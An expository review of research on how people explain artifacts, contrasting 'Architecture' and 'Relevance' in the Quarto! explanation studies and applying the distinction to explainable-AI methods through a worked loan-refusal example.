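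The coders marked 605 segments as Architecture and 273 as Relevance, or about 69 and 31 percent. These figures exclude the 44 percent of the transcripts that received no code, much of which was pauses, breathing and small talk. The balance varied considerably between pairs, but only one explainer never addressed Relevance. Comments on Relevance went beyond tactics. One explainer called it frustrating that "oneself is always the reason for losing", because the loser hands over the piece that completes the line.

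Architecture was most dominant in the first third of the conversations. Explainers described the pieces and the board, then referred back to them when they explained strategy. The researchers call this opening "laying out the tools". Relevance had its largest share in the middle third, but Architecture was still discussed more. When explainees repeated what they had understood, often near the end, they also mostly repeated Architecture.

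Pennington found a similar order among programmers in 1987. According to Terfloth and colleagues' summary of that work, programmers usually understand how the code runs before they understand the problem it solves. However, Pennington's programmers were trying to understand code, while the Quarto! explainers already understood the game and were choosing how to present it.

To find out why explainers chose this order, a researcher watched the recording with each of them right after the conversation, pausing to ask about scenes the team had picked out while it was taking place. The analysis covers ten of these interviews, because the technical set-up was not reliable until the second half of the study. It includes ten scenes from the beginnings of explanations and ten from after a shift to Relevance.

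Explainers gave 28 reasons for starting with Architecture, and 26 concerned their own plan for the explanation. Some thought the explainee had to know the components before hearing how the game proceeds. Others wanted to give the explainee a picture of the game, and one described the board as a smaller chessboard. In two conversations, the explainee had expressed a need for knowledge near the start, but neither explainer gave that as a reason.

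The reasons for moving to Relevance were more mixed. Nine of the 17 referred to something the explainee needed to know, and eight to the explainer's own intentions. One explainee had just heard that players choose pieces for each other and didn't understand why, since a player might hand over the winning piece. The explainer had to go into strategy to answer. Another explainer moved to Relevance without such a prompt, to pass on experience from playing the game.

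These interviews also show a limit of coding speech. One explainer described the similarities between the pieces at length, which counted as Architecture. When asked why, the explainer said that finding similarities was what the goal of the game really meant. Relevance had guided what the explainer chose to say before they expressed it in words. But people who watch themselves on video may find better reasons for what they said than they had at the time. The researchers mention nervousness and self-censorship as further risks.

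### When the listener shows an interest

The explainers in the 2023 study mostly followed their own plans at the start, but the researchers had not controlled what the explainees were interested in. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) controlled this interest in *Navigating the dual nature*, an experiment with 72 participants. The explainees were confederates of the researchers who pretended not to know Quarto! and showed interest in either its Architecture or its Relevance. The explainers' task was again to enable the explainee to win.

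| Listener's apparent interest | Architecture | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | about 72% | 28% |
| Relevance | about 60% | 40% |

Explainers clearly responded to a listener's interest in Relevance, but even then they spent about three utterances on Architecture for every two on Relevance. They recognised the interest in Relevance, yet their estimate of the listener's interest in Architecture was the same in both conditions. Terfloth and colleagues suggest that explainers assume an interest in Architecture from the beginning.

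The earlier study fits this suggestion. Architecture made up about 69 percent of its unprompted conversations, close to the 72 percent in what explainers said to listeners who showed an interest in it. That interest seems to have made little difference because explainers were already catering for it. The comparison is rough, since the 2023 figure includes what explainees said and the 2026 experiment did not include a group of listeners without a particular interest.

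In *Between Function and Meaning*, an account by the project's research centre, TRR 318, lead author Lutz Terfloth says that explainers adapted to their listeners' reactions "provided that this was consistent with their own explanatory plan." The task must have shaped that plan. Players need to know the rules to win a game, so explainers had good reason to cover the Architecture even when a listener seemed bored by it. Their persistence may therefore reflect the instruction to help someone win more than any general belief about how to explain artifacts.

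A different task could separate these possibilities. *Adding Why to What?* suggests telling some explainees that they will have to build or program the game, and others that they will have to decide whether it would make a good present for a friend. Someone choosing a present needs to know whether Quarto! is fun and how long it takes to learn, but doesn't need a list of all four traits. If explainers still spent 60 percent of their time on Architecture, habit would be a much better explanation than it is now.

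The experiment also covered gestures. An iconic gesture depicts something, as when an explainer draws a circle in the air to show that a piece is round. A pragmatic gesture helps to manage or emphasise what the speaker is saying. Iconic gestures were less common when the listener was interested in Architecture (8.7 percent) than when the listener was interested in Relevance (13.7 percent). The researchers had expected the opposite, because Architecture involves many shapes and sizes. Pragmatic gestures stayed about the same.

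The percentages compare listeners with different interests, and explainers in both conditions talked mostly about Architecture, so they don't show that people depict less when they talk about pieces than when they talk about strategy. Explainers may have taken more care to put shapes into words when the listener was interested in Architecture, or acted out more moves when the listener was interested in Relevance. Either way, a designer choosing gestures for an animated explaining system could not simply match iconic ones to a user's interest in Architecture.

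### The missing board

The researchers kept the game out of sight in both studies partly to draw out talk about Architecture, so the large share of Architecture probably partly reflects that choice, not just how people explain. Some explainers said in the interviews that they were surprised by the game's absence.

In the 2023 study, Architecture led Relevance by 605 segments to 273. If the game had been on the table and the amount of talk about Relevance had stayed the same, explainers would have had to drop 332 Architecture segments, or 55 percent, to erase that lead. That seems like a lot, because players still need to hear the rules about turns and winning when the pieces are in front of them. In the 2026 experiment, the split was 60 to 40, so losing a third of the Architecture talk would make the two equal, which is easier to imagine.

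The order probably depends more on the game's absence than the overall share does. Explainers who described the pieces first to give the listener a picture of the game would not have needed to if the listener had been looking at it. The absence may also have affected gestures. Lazarov and Grimminger (2025), in *Different explanation topics, different gestural dimensions?*, note that explainers use gestures to build an imagined space when the thing they are explaining is absent.

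*Explain with, rather than explain to* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from 20 conversations in which one adult explained unfamiliar objects to another, with some objects present and others absent. Explainees asked mainly for an object's name and facts about it, but they asked about its function more often when it was in front of them. Seeing how an object is built may leave people more attention for what it is for, or a strange object on the table may simply make them wonder about its purpose. In either case, a visible game might have moved the Quarto! conversations towards Relevance, though the study counted explainees' questions and not what explainers chose to say.

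*Scales manual WP 2.1* (Buhl, Herrmann and Bolinger, 2025) describes a study with 117 students from a related project at Paderborn, in which each explainer first explained Quarto! without the pieces and then continued while the pair played. The manual documents questionnaires about how the partners saw each other, but the recordings could also be used to compare what was said with and without the game present. However, the explainee had already heard about the pieces by the time the game appeared, so talk about Architecture should fall whether or not seeing them made a difference. A proper test would need one group of pairs with the game and another without it.

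The researchers defend the game's absence as a "black box scenario", which they regard as the normal case. This is reasonable for AI, since nobody can lay out a trained model's weights for a user to inspect. Software engineers have a similar difficulty with large programs and may draw a diagram instead. But users of an AI system usually work with a screen they can see, while the board and the pieces that a Quarto! player has to handle were hidden. An explanation of an AI system can therefore start by pointing at the features on the screen.

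### Should a machine copy this?

The researchers hope that patterns in human explanation can guide the design of systems that give explanations. These patterns can do so only if they help the listener and suit artifacts other than a small board game.

Listeners might not choose the same order. McCarthy and Keil found in 2023 that adults prefer to hear what something is for before they hear how it works. Terfloth and colleagues think this doesn't really conflict with their own findings. In their view, purpose is easier to follow and can leave people with a superficial sense of understanding, so explainers do well to explain Architecture first. This could be right, but the interviews give it limited support. Explainers did say that components were a prerequisite, but most were students who had played only a few games, and they may simply have planned to start with what was easiest to say. Listeners'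 preferences are also weak evidence, because people can prefer explanations that teach them less. The researchers later ran a better test, which measured what explainees could do after the explanation.

Describing the important components may work well for Quarto!, but it may be impossible for a complicated system. As *Adding Why to What?* points out, an explainee could not remember them all, and an explanation that covered them would be too long for most purposes. The paper also mentions interface design, which tries to let people use things competently without understanding how they work inside. If a patient asks whether a 30 percent risk is a reason to postpone an operation, describing the program's inputs would be little help, though someone who had just learned about the program might naturally start there.

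A machine also has less reason than a person to stick to a fixed plan. Human explainers have to decide what to say next while they talk, and changing course takes effort. Software can prepare several ways to present the same material and choose between them based on the user's questions. When the explainee asked why anyone would hand over a winning piece, the explainer departed from the plan and answered with strategy. That response seems better to copy than the 60 to 40 ratio, which is specific to Quarto!, the task of winning it and an empty table.

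## Whether connecting the two sides improves understanding

People who explain Quarto! tend to begin with Architecture and say more about it than about Relevance. To judge whether this is a good way to explain, researchers have to decide what counts as understanding and then test what explainees learn.

### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues distinguish comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. People can usually put what they comprehend into words, while some enabledness may be tacit. Both forms of understanding range continuously from shallow to deep.

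The main example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". It repeats a verse while a counter is above zero, lowering the counter by one each time. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and when the verse repeats. Someone with deep comprehension also sees that the repeated code changes the number the program checks, and may notice that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness.

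A person can have one form of understanding without the other. Native English speakers know when to say "I am eating" and when to say "I eat", but many couldn't state the rule. Someone who has read everything about spinning wheels may still make bad yarn. Buschmeier and colleagues think that extreme cases are rare, because each form helps the other develop. A beginner who tinkers with the program learns what the counter does, which makes the next change easier. The two forms are also hard to measure separately, because comprehension only shows when people do something with it, such as answer a question.

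Buschmeier and colleagues use "agency" for the ability to control a situation flexibly and adapt it to one's own goals, which a person gains by having both forms of understanding to a high degree. In their AI example, a bank's website rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks how the decision would change with a different income, amount or term. The applicant learns that small changes to several figures can work better than a large change to one, becomes able to predict the bank's decisions, and can then choose what to apply for.

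The distinction between comprehension and enabledness is separate from the one between Architecture and Relevance. In Quarto!, knowing that every piece has four traits is comprehension of the Architecture, and knowing that safe pieces run out as the board fills is comprehension of the Relevance. Picking a safe piece in an actual position requires enabledness and draws on both the Architecture and the Relevance.

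### Why acting might take both sides

Psychologists draw a distinction similar to the one between Architecture and Relevance. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* (2019), define mechanistic understanding as a grasp of parts, processes and immediate causes, and functional understanding as a grasp of functions, goals and purposes. For example, the mechanistic explanation of an alarm clock's beeping is that a circuit connects a power source to a buzzer, and the functional explanation is that it beeps to wake its owner.

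They are fairly confident that the two kinds of understanding concern different things in the world. They argue more tentatively that the two also differ in how they relate the mind to the world. One reason they give is that a thing's function provides a standard for judging it, as Kroes and Meijers argued about good and bad hammers.

The two kinds of explanation also lead people to different conclusions. In an experiment in *Explanation and inference* (2014), Lombrozo and Gwynne told participants about an invented plant, the narp. A gene causes its speckled pattern, and the pattern attracts butterflies that help pollinate it. Participants explained in a sentence why narps are speckled, then judged whether other facts about the pattern, such as its high contrast, would hold for other plants. Those who explained the speckles by their function were more inclined to think these facts would hold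 for another plant that attracts butterflies, and less inclined to think they would hold for a plant with the same gene.

For routine actions, functional understanding is often enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can set an alarm clock without knowing any electronics, by assuming that it works as designed. But if the alarm stays silent, the owner needs some idea of the mechanism to think of checking the battery. Someone who knew only the circuit wouldn't know that silence at the set time was a fault. If connecting the two sides helps people act, it should therefore help most in new situations. A Quarto! player faces a new situation at nearly every turn, where the rules determine which moves are possible and the aim of the game determines which are good.

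This is an argument for an effect, and Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld don't test it. The match with Architecture is also loose, because the rules of a board game are conventions and don't cause anything the way a circuit does. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld do describe a finding that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of devices such as helicopters and flush toilets, possibly because they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. In a test of the effect, asking explainees whether they have understood is therefore a poor substitute for giving them problems to solve.

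### Three ways to explain Quarto!

In the experiment for *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth and colleagues controlled what explainers said and tested the explainees afterwards. The explainers were five student assistants who had each attended a half-hour workshop, split equally between the dual-nature theory, coded transcripts, and a quiz in which they sorted utterances into Architecture and Relevance. Each assistant explained the game in all three conditions, without a script and with the game again out of sight. The explainees believed the assistants were ordinary participants. The analysis covers 104 explainees, all university students and native German speakers who didn't already know the game.

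In the Architecture-focused condition, explainers concentrated on the pieces and rules and mentioned Relevance only as much as the conversation needed. In the Relevance-focused condition, they did the opposite. In the integrated condition, they gave both sides about equal attention and added bridging statements about how a feature of the Architecture enables or limits something on the Relevance side. For example, an explainer might say that both players share one set of pieces, so neither can save up the piece they need to win.

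| Condition | Explainees tested | Architecture | Relevance | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture-focused | 36 | 71.7% | 5.9% | 4 min 26 s |
| Relevance-focused | 35 | 26.0% | 57.1% | 8 min 34 s |
| Integrated | 33 | 44.4% | 38.7% | 7 min 35 s |

The percentages are shares of what the explainers said, and most of the rest was not coded. The explainers clearly followed their instructions. Explainees rated the conversations about equally natural in all three conditions, at around 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

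The questionnaire had 34 items, of which 31 tested understanding. The comprehension score came from 25 statements that explainees agreed or disagreed with, 13 about Architecture and 12 about Relevance. The enabledness score came from six items that each showed a situation in the game and offered three to eight possible answers. Of the other three items, one checked attention and two identified participants.

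The first two of Terfloth and colleagues' three hypotheses made the same prediction, that Architecture-focused explanations would produce better comprehension but lower enabledness than Relevance-focused ones. The results did not support this. The two focused groups did not differ significantly on either score, and the Architecture group scored slightly higher on enabledness.

The third hypothesis was that integrated explanations would produce higher comprehension and enabledness scores than either kind of focused explanation. They made no detectable difference to comprehension (p = .349), but the integrated group scored higher on enabledness than the two focused groups combined (p = .030). If the type of explanation made no difference to enabledness, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3 of every 100 such experiments.

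The effect was modest. The type of explanation accounted for about 4.5 percent of the variation in enabledness scores (partial eta squared = .045). The reported test statistics imply that a randomly chosen explainee from the integrated group would score higher than one from the focused group about 63 percent of the time, counting ties as half, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

### How strong is the result?

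The p-value of .030 depends on merging the two focused groups. When Terfloth and colleagues compared all three groups at once, the difference in enabledness was not significant (p = .087). This doesn't invalidate the finding, because a three-way test checks for any difference and is less sensitive to the particular one a theory predicts. The timing of the decision to merge the groups matters more. The researchers call the comparison planned, but they partly justify it by saying that the two focused groups had come out equal, which they could only have known after looking at the data. They don't report registering the plan in advance. They also tested two kinds of understanding, and the usual strict correction for two tests would require a p-value below .025.

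The merged comparison also can't show that integrated explanations beat each focused kind, although the paper's discussion section includes that claim. Against the Relevance group alone, the advantage had a p-value of .064 after correction for multiple comparisons. Against the Architecture group alone, the p-value was .156 even without correction, and the integrated explainee did better in about 60 percent of random pairings. The comparison with Architecture is more useful in practice because untrained explainers already lean towards Architecture, so it addresses what they would gain by switching to integrated explanations.

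The result also depends on two explainees, whom Terfloth and colleagues excluded for failing the attention check. With them included, the p-value rises to .111. Excluding them was reasonable, since the check had nothing to do with Quarto! and their answers looked like patterned responding. But the group sizes imply that both were in the integrated condition, which had 35 recorded conversations and only 33 test scores. Dropping two poor scorers from that condition and none from the other raises its average relative to the other's. An effect that loses significance when two of 106 people are included is too fragile to support much of a conclusion.

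The enabledness score is noisy. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items on a scale rise and fall together, was .49 for the six enabledness items, and researchers often look for at least .70. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, it would take about 15 items of the same kind to reach .70. Terfloth and colleagues reply that random error usually hides differences, so the real effect is probably larger than the one they measured. This reply is weak because the effect was not secure to begin with. In a small study with a noisy measure, only a gap that happens to come out large will reach significance, so significant gaps are often exaggerated. Neither argument settles the size of the effect, and the low alpha also leaves it unclear whether the six items measure one ability or several.

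The comprehension score has a different problem, which mainly affects the first two hypotheses. While developing the questionnaire, the researchers ran two rounds of factor analysis, which finds out which items belong together. It did not separate the Architecture items from the Relevance items, so they combined both sets into one score. But the two groups could easily have had the same combined score even if one had learned more about the pieces and the other more about strategy. Many explainees also got nearly everything right on several items, which left little room for differences. The study is therefore not good evidence that it doesn't matter which side an explainer stresses.

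An experiment that tested the two sides separately suggests that it matters. In *Strong but wrong*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) taught 80 adults either the function or the mechanism of something unfamiliar, such as a laser welder or a fish's swim bladder. Everyone then answered three questions about function and three about mechanism. Guessing would give an average of 0.75 correct answers out of three.

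| Taught | Function questions (of 3) | Mechanism questions (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Mechanism only | 2.13 | 2.34 |

Each group did better than the other on what it had been taught. Both also did far better than guessing on what they had not been taught, so people can apparently infer a good deal about one side from the other, though the pictures in the lessons may have revealed some of what was not taught. Quarto! explainees could probably make similar inferences, especially since even the Relevance-focused explanations were 26 percent Architecture. This may be why the two focused groups had such similar results.

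The explainers had studied the theory behind the experiment and always knew which condition they were in, so they may have explained better when giving the kind of explanation the theory recommends. The similar ratings for naturalness are some reassurance, but a conversation can be natural and still be less careful. The reported tests also treat the 104 explainees as independent, although they shared only five explainers.

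### Covering both sides or connecting them?

Suppose that the advantage is real. It still might not come from the bridging statements, because the integrated explanations also contained more material than the Architecture-focused ones. Multiplying each share in the first table by the average length gives a rough idea of how much each group heard:

| Condition | Architecture | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
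| Architecture-focused | about 190 s | about 15 s |
| Relevance-focused | about 135 s | about 295 s |
| Integrated | about 200 s | about 175 s |

The integrated group heard as much about the Architecture as the group that specialised in it, plus nearly three minutes about Relevance. Its members may have chosen better moves simply because they knew more.

Terfloth and colleagues point out that the Relevance-focused explanations were about as long as the integrated ones but brought no such benefit, which counts against the idea that any extra talk helps. Players may still just need a reasonable amount of both kinds of information, regardless of whether the explainer or the explainee connects them. A fourth condition could test this by matching the integrated one in content and length but leaving out the bridging statements.

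The recordings provide little evidence on whether connecting the two sides improves understanding. The researchers calculated how often each conversation switched between Architecture and Relevance, and found no significant relation to any of the scores. But an explainer can switch from the pieces to tactics without saying how they are related, so counting switches doesn't measure bridging. The researchers don't report how many bridging statements the explainers made, or whether explainees who heard more of them did better. Their conclusion that explicit integration is what counts therefore goes beyond what they measured.

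Some of the cited studies do concern connections between the two sides. Kallia found in 2023 that successful programmers systematically link what code does to the goal of the problem, while struggling students stay with the details of the code. In 1986 Miyake observed pairs of people working out how a sewing machine stitches, and those who reached a deep understanding kept going back and forth between what a part was for and how it worked. In both studies, people made the connections themselves. Making them may have improved their understanding, or they may have been able to make them because they already understood more. Neither study shows that hearing someone else's connections improves understanding.

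### Which side should come first?

The preference for hearing about purpose first is fairly robust. McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain?*, asked 160 adults whether a teacher should first teach what a thing is for or how it works, and most chose what it is for. Another 320 adults each rated a single explanation, and gave higher ratings when purpose came before mechanism.

This may reflect a wish to hear about the whole before its parts more than an interest in purpose. Participants had no clear preference between hearing first how a whole machine works and hearing first what one part of it is for, but they wanted to hear how the whole works before what a part of a part is for. An explainer of Quarto! might therefore satisfy most listeners by first saying that it is a two-player board game a bit like Connect Four, then going through the pieces as explainers usually do.

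Explaining function first, as people tend to prefer, doesn't seem to improve learning. In another experiment, McCarthy and colleagues gave 96 adults a lesson with function first, a lesson with mechanism first, or no lesson. Both lessons helped a great deal. The order made no difference on the function questions, but nearly everyone who had a lesson got these right, so a small benefit would have been hard to see. On the mechanism questions, people who read the mechanism first averaged about 2.3 out of 3, against 2.0 for those who read the function first. This difference favored the less popular order but was not quite significant (p = .061). However, the lessons were short texts that participants read alone, so a confused reader couldn't ask what the thing was for.

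The experiment on integrated explanations is consistent with this. Within the integrated condition, Terfloth and colleagues found almost no correlation (.06) between the share of Architecture in the opening third and the enabledness score. With only 33 people, they could have detected only a strong correlation. The openings also probably varied little, since Architecture made up on average 81 percent of their coded content. An integrated explanation that starts with Relevance has hardly been tried. The Relevance-focused explanations did start with Relevance, and their listeners scored no better than the others.

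Terfloth and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an explaining system could open with Relevance, such as what a decision means for the user and what the user can do about it, before it turns to technical detail. Their evidence is that explainees who heard almost nothing but Architecture mostly talked about Architecture themselves, while those in the other two conditions talked about a more even mixture. But the difference only appeared after the first third of the conversation, and it appeared in the integrated condition too, where Relevance mostly came later. This suggests that explainees are unlikely to bring up Relevance if the explainer never does, but it is little evidence about when the explainer should bring it up.

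A simpler reason to open some explanations with Relevance is that the user has asked about it. None of the evidence on learning gives a reason to delay the answer.

### Artifacts other than a board game

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a digital artifact, although Terfloth and colleagues call for it. In the closest study they mention, by Register and Ko (2020), people learned how a machine learning model works. Those who learned with personally meaningful data gained more agency than those who learned with ambiguous data. This supports the general idea of tying a mechanism to something the learner cares about, but the study varied the data rather than the explanation of the connection.

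Terfloth and colleagues expect larger differences between the conditions with a more complex artifact, since fewer people would get everything right and it would be harder to infer one side from the other. That seems plausible. It would also be harder to find explainers who could connect the two sides. The paper cites a 2011 study in which even experienced teachers had trouble telling an artifact's structural properties from its functions, let alone connecting them.

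A repetition would have to be larger, with about 75 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size found here, and more if the true effect is smaller. It could also measure enabledness more directly. The explainers' task was to enable the other person to win, and pairs could choose to play two rounds of Quarto! after the questionnaire, but the paper reports no results from those games. For AI systems, Buschmeier and colleagues mention an experiment by Mindlin and colleagues (2024) that measured how well people could predict a model's output after a dialogue with an explaining system. Running a test like that with and without bridging statements in the dialogue would come much closer to showing whether those statements help people understand AI systems.

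## Explaining an AI system on both sides

Someone explaining Quarto! already knows the rules and only has to choose what to say about them. Someone explaining an AI system usually needs a method for learning about the system first, and every method leaves things out. A small invented example makes it easier to see what each method provides.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

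score = 37 + 1.5 × (years of credit history) − ⅓ × (debt ratio) + 0.5 × (income)

The debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes to repaying debts, and income is measured in thousands of euros a year. The bank approves applications that score at least 60. One applicant has four years of credit history, a debt ratio of 45 percent and an income of €52,000. The score is 37 + 6 − 15 + 26 = 54, so the bank refuses the loan.

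As with the kidney estimate, SHAP divides the gap between this score and the average among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give a simple rule for linear models with independent inputs. Each contribution is the input's weight times its distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
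|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 4 years | 10 years | 1.5 per year | 1.5 × (4 − 10) = −9 |
| Debt ratio | 45% | 30% | −⅓ per percentage point | −⅓ × (45 − 30) = −5 |
| Income | €52,000 | €40,000 | 0.5 per €1,000 | 0.5 × (52 − 40) = +6 |

An applicant with average values scores 62, and 62 − 9 − 5 + 6 = 54. (For linear models, Lundberg and Lee give the formula's constant as the starting point, which is 37 here. This must be a slip, because the sum would then be 29, and their general definition starts from the average prediction.)

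The contributions explain why this applicant scored 8 points below the average. But the applicant probably wants to know why the bank refused, which depends on the 6 points between 54 and the pass mark. An applicant who confuses the two might lower the debt ratio only to the average of 30 percent, which would remove the −5 for debt but still fail with a score of 59. Each point gained takes a drop of three percentage points, so gaining 6 points means lowering the ratio by 18, to 27 percent.

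"With a debt ratio of 27 percent, you would have passed" is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Credit history contributes the most, but a counterfactual based on it would be much worse because the applicant would have to wait four years.

A further problem is that the simple SHAP rule assumes that inputs vary independently, but income and the debt ratio don't. Based on the weight of income alone, the applicant would need to earn €12,000 more. However, the debt ratio is a share of income, so it falls when income rises. With an income of €60,000 and the same debts, the ratio would be 39 percent and the score would be 37 + 6 − 13 + 30 = 60, so an extra €8,000 is enough.

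So far, all of this is Architecture apart from the hints about what the applicant could do. The bank might add this on the Relevance side:

"We use this score to estimate how likely you are to repay a new loan. The refusal doesn't affect your current account, and you can apply again at any time. Before you do, you could pay off some debt, or ask a loan officer to check our figures."

No analysis of the formula could produce these sentences, because they depend on the bank's policies. Two bridging statements could then connect them to the formula:

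- "You lose one point for every three percentage points of debt ratio, so cutting your repayments from €1,950 to €1,170 a month would bring you up to the pass mark."
- "The formula uses only your credit history, debt ratio and income, so it can't take account of rent you have paid on time. A loan officer can."

Unlike similar advice based on the kidney program, the advice about debt is sound, because the loan applicant cares about the bank's decision and the score determines that decision. But the advice holds only while the bank keeps the same formula, and paying off that much debt could take a year or more.

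### What each method covers

Researchers usually classify explanation methods by how they work. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, instead grouped them by the form in which users see them and listed the questions each form can answer. For instance, feature attribution for a single case answers "Why?", and a counterfactual answers "How could I get a different result?" The table below sorts the main methods by Architecture and Relevance, and adds two kinds of written information that need no algorithm.

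| Method | Example from the loan | Architecture | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | −9, −5 and +6 | How much each input counted | Very little |
| Counterfactual | A debt ratio of 27% would pass | Where the outcome changes | What the applicant could do, if the change is possible |
| Example-based explanation | A similar applicant who got the loan | Which cases the model treats alike | A precedent to follow or to argue from |
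| Model documentation | Past loans used as data, and error rates | Data, inputs and test results | Which uses the tests support |
| Statement of purpose and limits | The score estimates repayment and leaves out rent | Only the reasons for the limits | What the score is for and when to look elsewhere |

Counterfactuals involve both sides most directly. The 27 percent is both a fact about the formula and a target for the applicant. But an algorithm that searches for the smallest change has no information about which changes people can make. "With four more years of credit history, you would have passed" is just as true, but useless to someone who needs the money this spring. To get useful counterfactuals, a developer has to decide which inputs people can change and how difficult each change would be. These are questions about Relevance, although the developer encodes the answers as software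 settings.

Which side an example falls on depends more on the user's work. One designer told Liao and colleagues that people who use tools for analysing natural resources already reason by analogy, and similar cases help them work out when something formed. For them, an example is evidence about the question they are working on. A rejected loan applicant who is shown a similar person who got a loan is mostly left asking what made the difference.

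### What users ask

*Questioning the AI* presents an "XAI Question Bank", a list of questions users might ask about an AI system. The researchers started with nine types of question. They derived most of these from what existing algorithms could answer, such as "Why?", "Why not?" and "What if?", and added questions about the system's data, output and performance. This starting point favoured Architecture. They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know, and collected 170 user questions.

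Of these questions, 124 fitted the nine types and 46 did not. Liao and colleagues set 22 of the 46 aside as too specific to one product. The rest included questions about how the system would change, what its terms meant and what had happened to other users. Even within the original types, users often asked for something that algorithms didn't supply. When asking about output, they most often wanted to know how to make the best use of it. One designer described users' uncertainty as "what do I need to do with this output".

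Designers often ranked "Why?" at the top and said that users tended to ask it after a surprise. A surprised user usually has another outcome in mind and is asking "Why not what I expected?" One designer had used LIME, another attribution method, on predictions about which clothes would sell. LIME could attribute a prediction of poor trouser sales to the boot cut, but the designer wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better. Liao and colleagues found only three user questions about changed inputs, but suggest that demand may grow as people discover that such answers exist.

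These results came from designers at one company, who reported what their users wanted. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), only a few later papers used the question bank to study users directly. The wording of a question also may not show why someone is asking it. An applicant who asks how the lender calculated the debt ratio may be curious about the method or may suspect a mistake. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) therefore recommends asking people why they would ask a question and what a good answer would look like. The researchers did this with nine doctors and research nurses.

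For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "point of view", by which they meant something like a colleague's medical standards. When they ask a colleague for a second opinion, they know roughly how that person judges cases and can allow for it.

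Most of this explanation belongs in documentation. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes training materials for pathologists that cover strengths and limits, the errors typical of AI, and the source of the "ground truth", the answers the developers treated as correct. The source of the ground truth connects the two sides because it is a fact about the training data from which a pathologist can also learn whose standards the system follows.

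More recent studies have looked at other kinds of user. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people six half-minute driving videos, two showing crashes and two showing near-crashes. The participants believed they were watching a self-driving car and could send it questions, but a hidden researcher answered them. They asked more than 300 questions, including what the car had noticed, why it had acted as it did, what such cars can do, and how they work in general. They also disputed some of the car's decisions.

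In a second experiment, 83 people watched similar scenes with no explanation, a fixed text, answers to their own questions, or both the text and answers. Those who received both understood the car's decisions better than those who received no explanation or only answers. This suggests that an explaining system shouldn't just wait for questions, perhaps because people need some information before they know what to ask. Molaei and colleagues don't report that receiving both worked better than the text alone, so the answers may have added little. The footage came from a study of human drivers, so the "AI decisions" were people's decisions, and nobody could have looked up how an algorithm had made them.

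Some users also need help with the vocabulary. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) collected questions that people without AI training asked about explanations of a model, and 87 of the questions were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is. Specialists in other fields may have such questions too. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians rated their familiarity with AI decision support at about 2.8 out of 5 on average. Senior clinicians had often used it less than junior ones.

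These studies show that people ask about both Architecture and Relevance. None of the studies sorted questions into these two categories, so they can't show how interest divides between them.

### When an explanation leaves something out

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) is the study closest to the invented loan. The researchers trained a small neural network to assess requests for a higher credit card limit, using six facts about each applicant. Nine participants saw three explanations of its decisions: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how an applicant's result would change if one fact varied. The researchers asked participants for some information that an explanation contained and some that it didn't.

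Participants generally read the information shown correctly, but when something was missing, they often made it up without noticing. For example, some inferred how important each fact was from features of the curves. Similarly, someone looking at the SHAP chart for the invented loan might conclude that the bank would approve the loan once the debt ratio was average, although the chart doesn't show the pass mark.

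Giving people more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the chatbot. When a user draws a conclusion that an explanation can't support, the new version points out why and offers a different explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 participants, this made people significantly better at recognising what they could not learn from an explanation.

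This gives some support to bridging statements that describe a limit, like the one about rent. But the participants learned about the limits of the explaining system, such as what a SHAP chart leaves out, while the rent statement is about the bank's formula. The study also does not test statements about what the system makes possible.

### Do attributions describe the computation?

Everything above assumes that the facts about Architecture are correct. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its result. The SHAP values for the loan are faithful, since anyone can check them against the formula, but even in this case other values would also be correct.

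Suppose the bank compares the applicant with people whose loans it approved. These people average 12 years of credit history, a debt ratio of 24 percent and an income of €42,000, which gives a score of 68. The applicant's contributions are now −12, −7 and +5, which again lead to 54. The formula and the applicant are the same, but credit history now lowers the score by twelve points instead of nine.

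Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Besides the reference case, a method may depend on how it defines an "absent" input or on which similar cases it counts as near. These choices greatly affect explanations of complex models. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

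Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two attributions is correct. That seems right for a question like "How important was my credit history?", but the problem matters less when somebody can test the user's question. Whether a debt ratio of 27 percent would pass has a definite answer, which the bank can find by running the program again.

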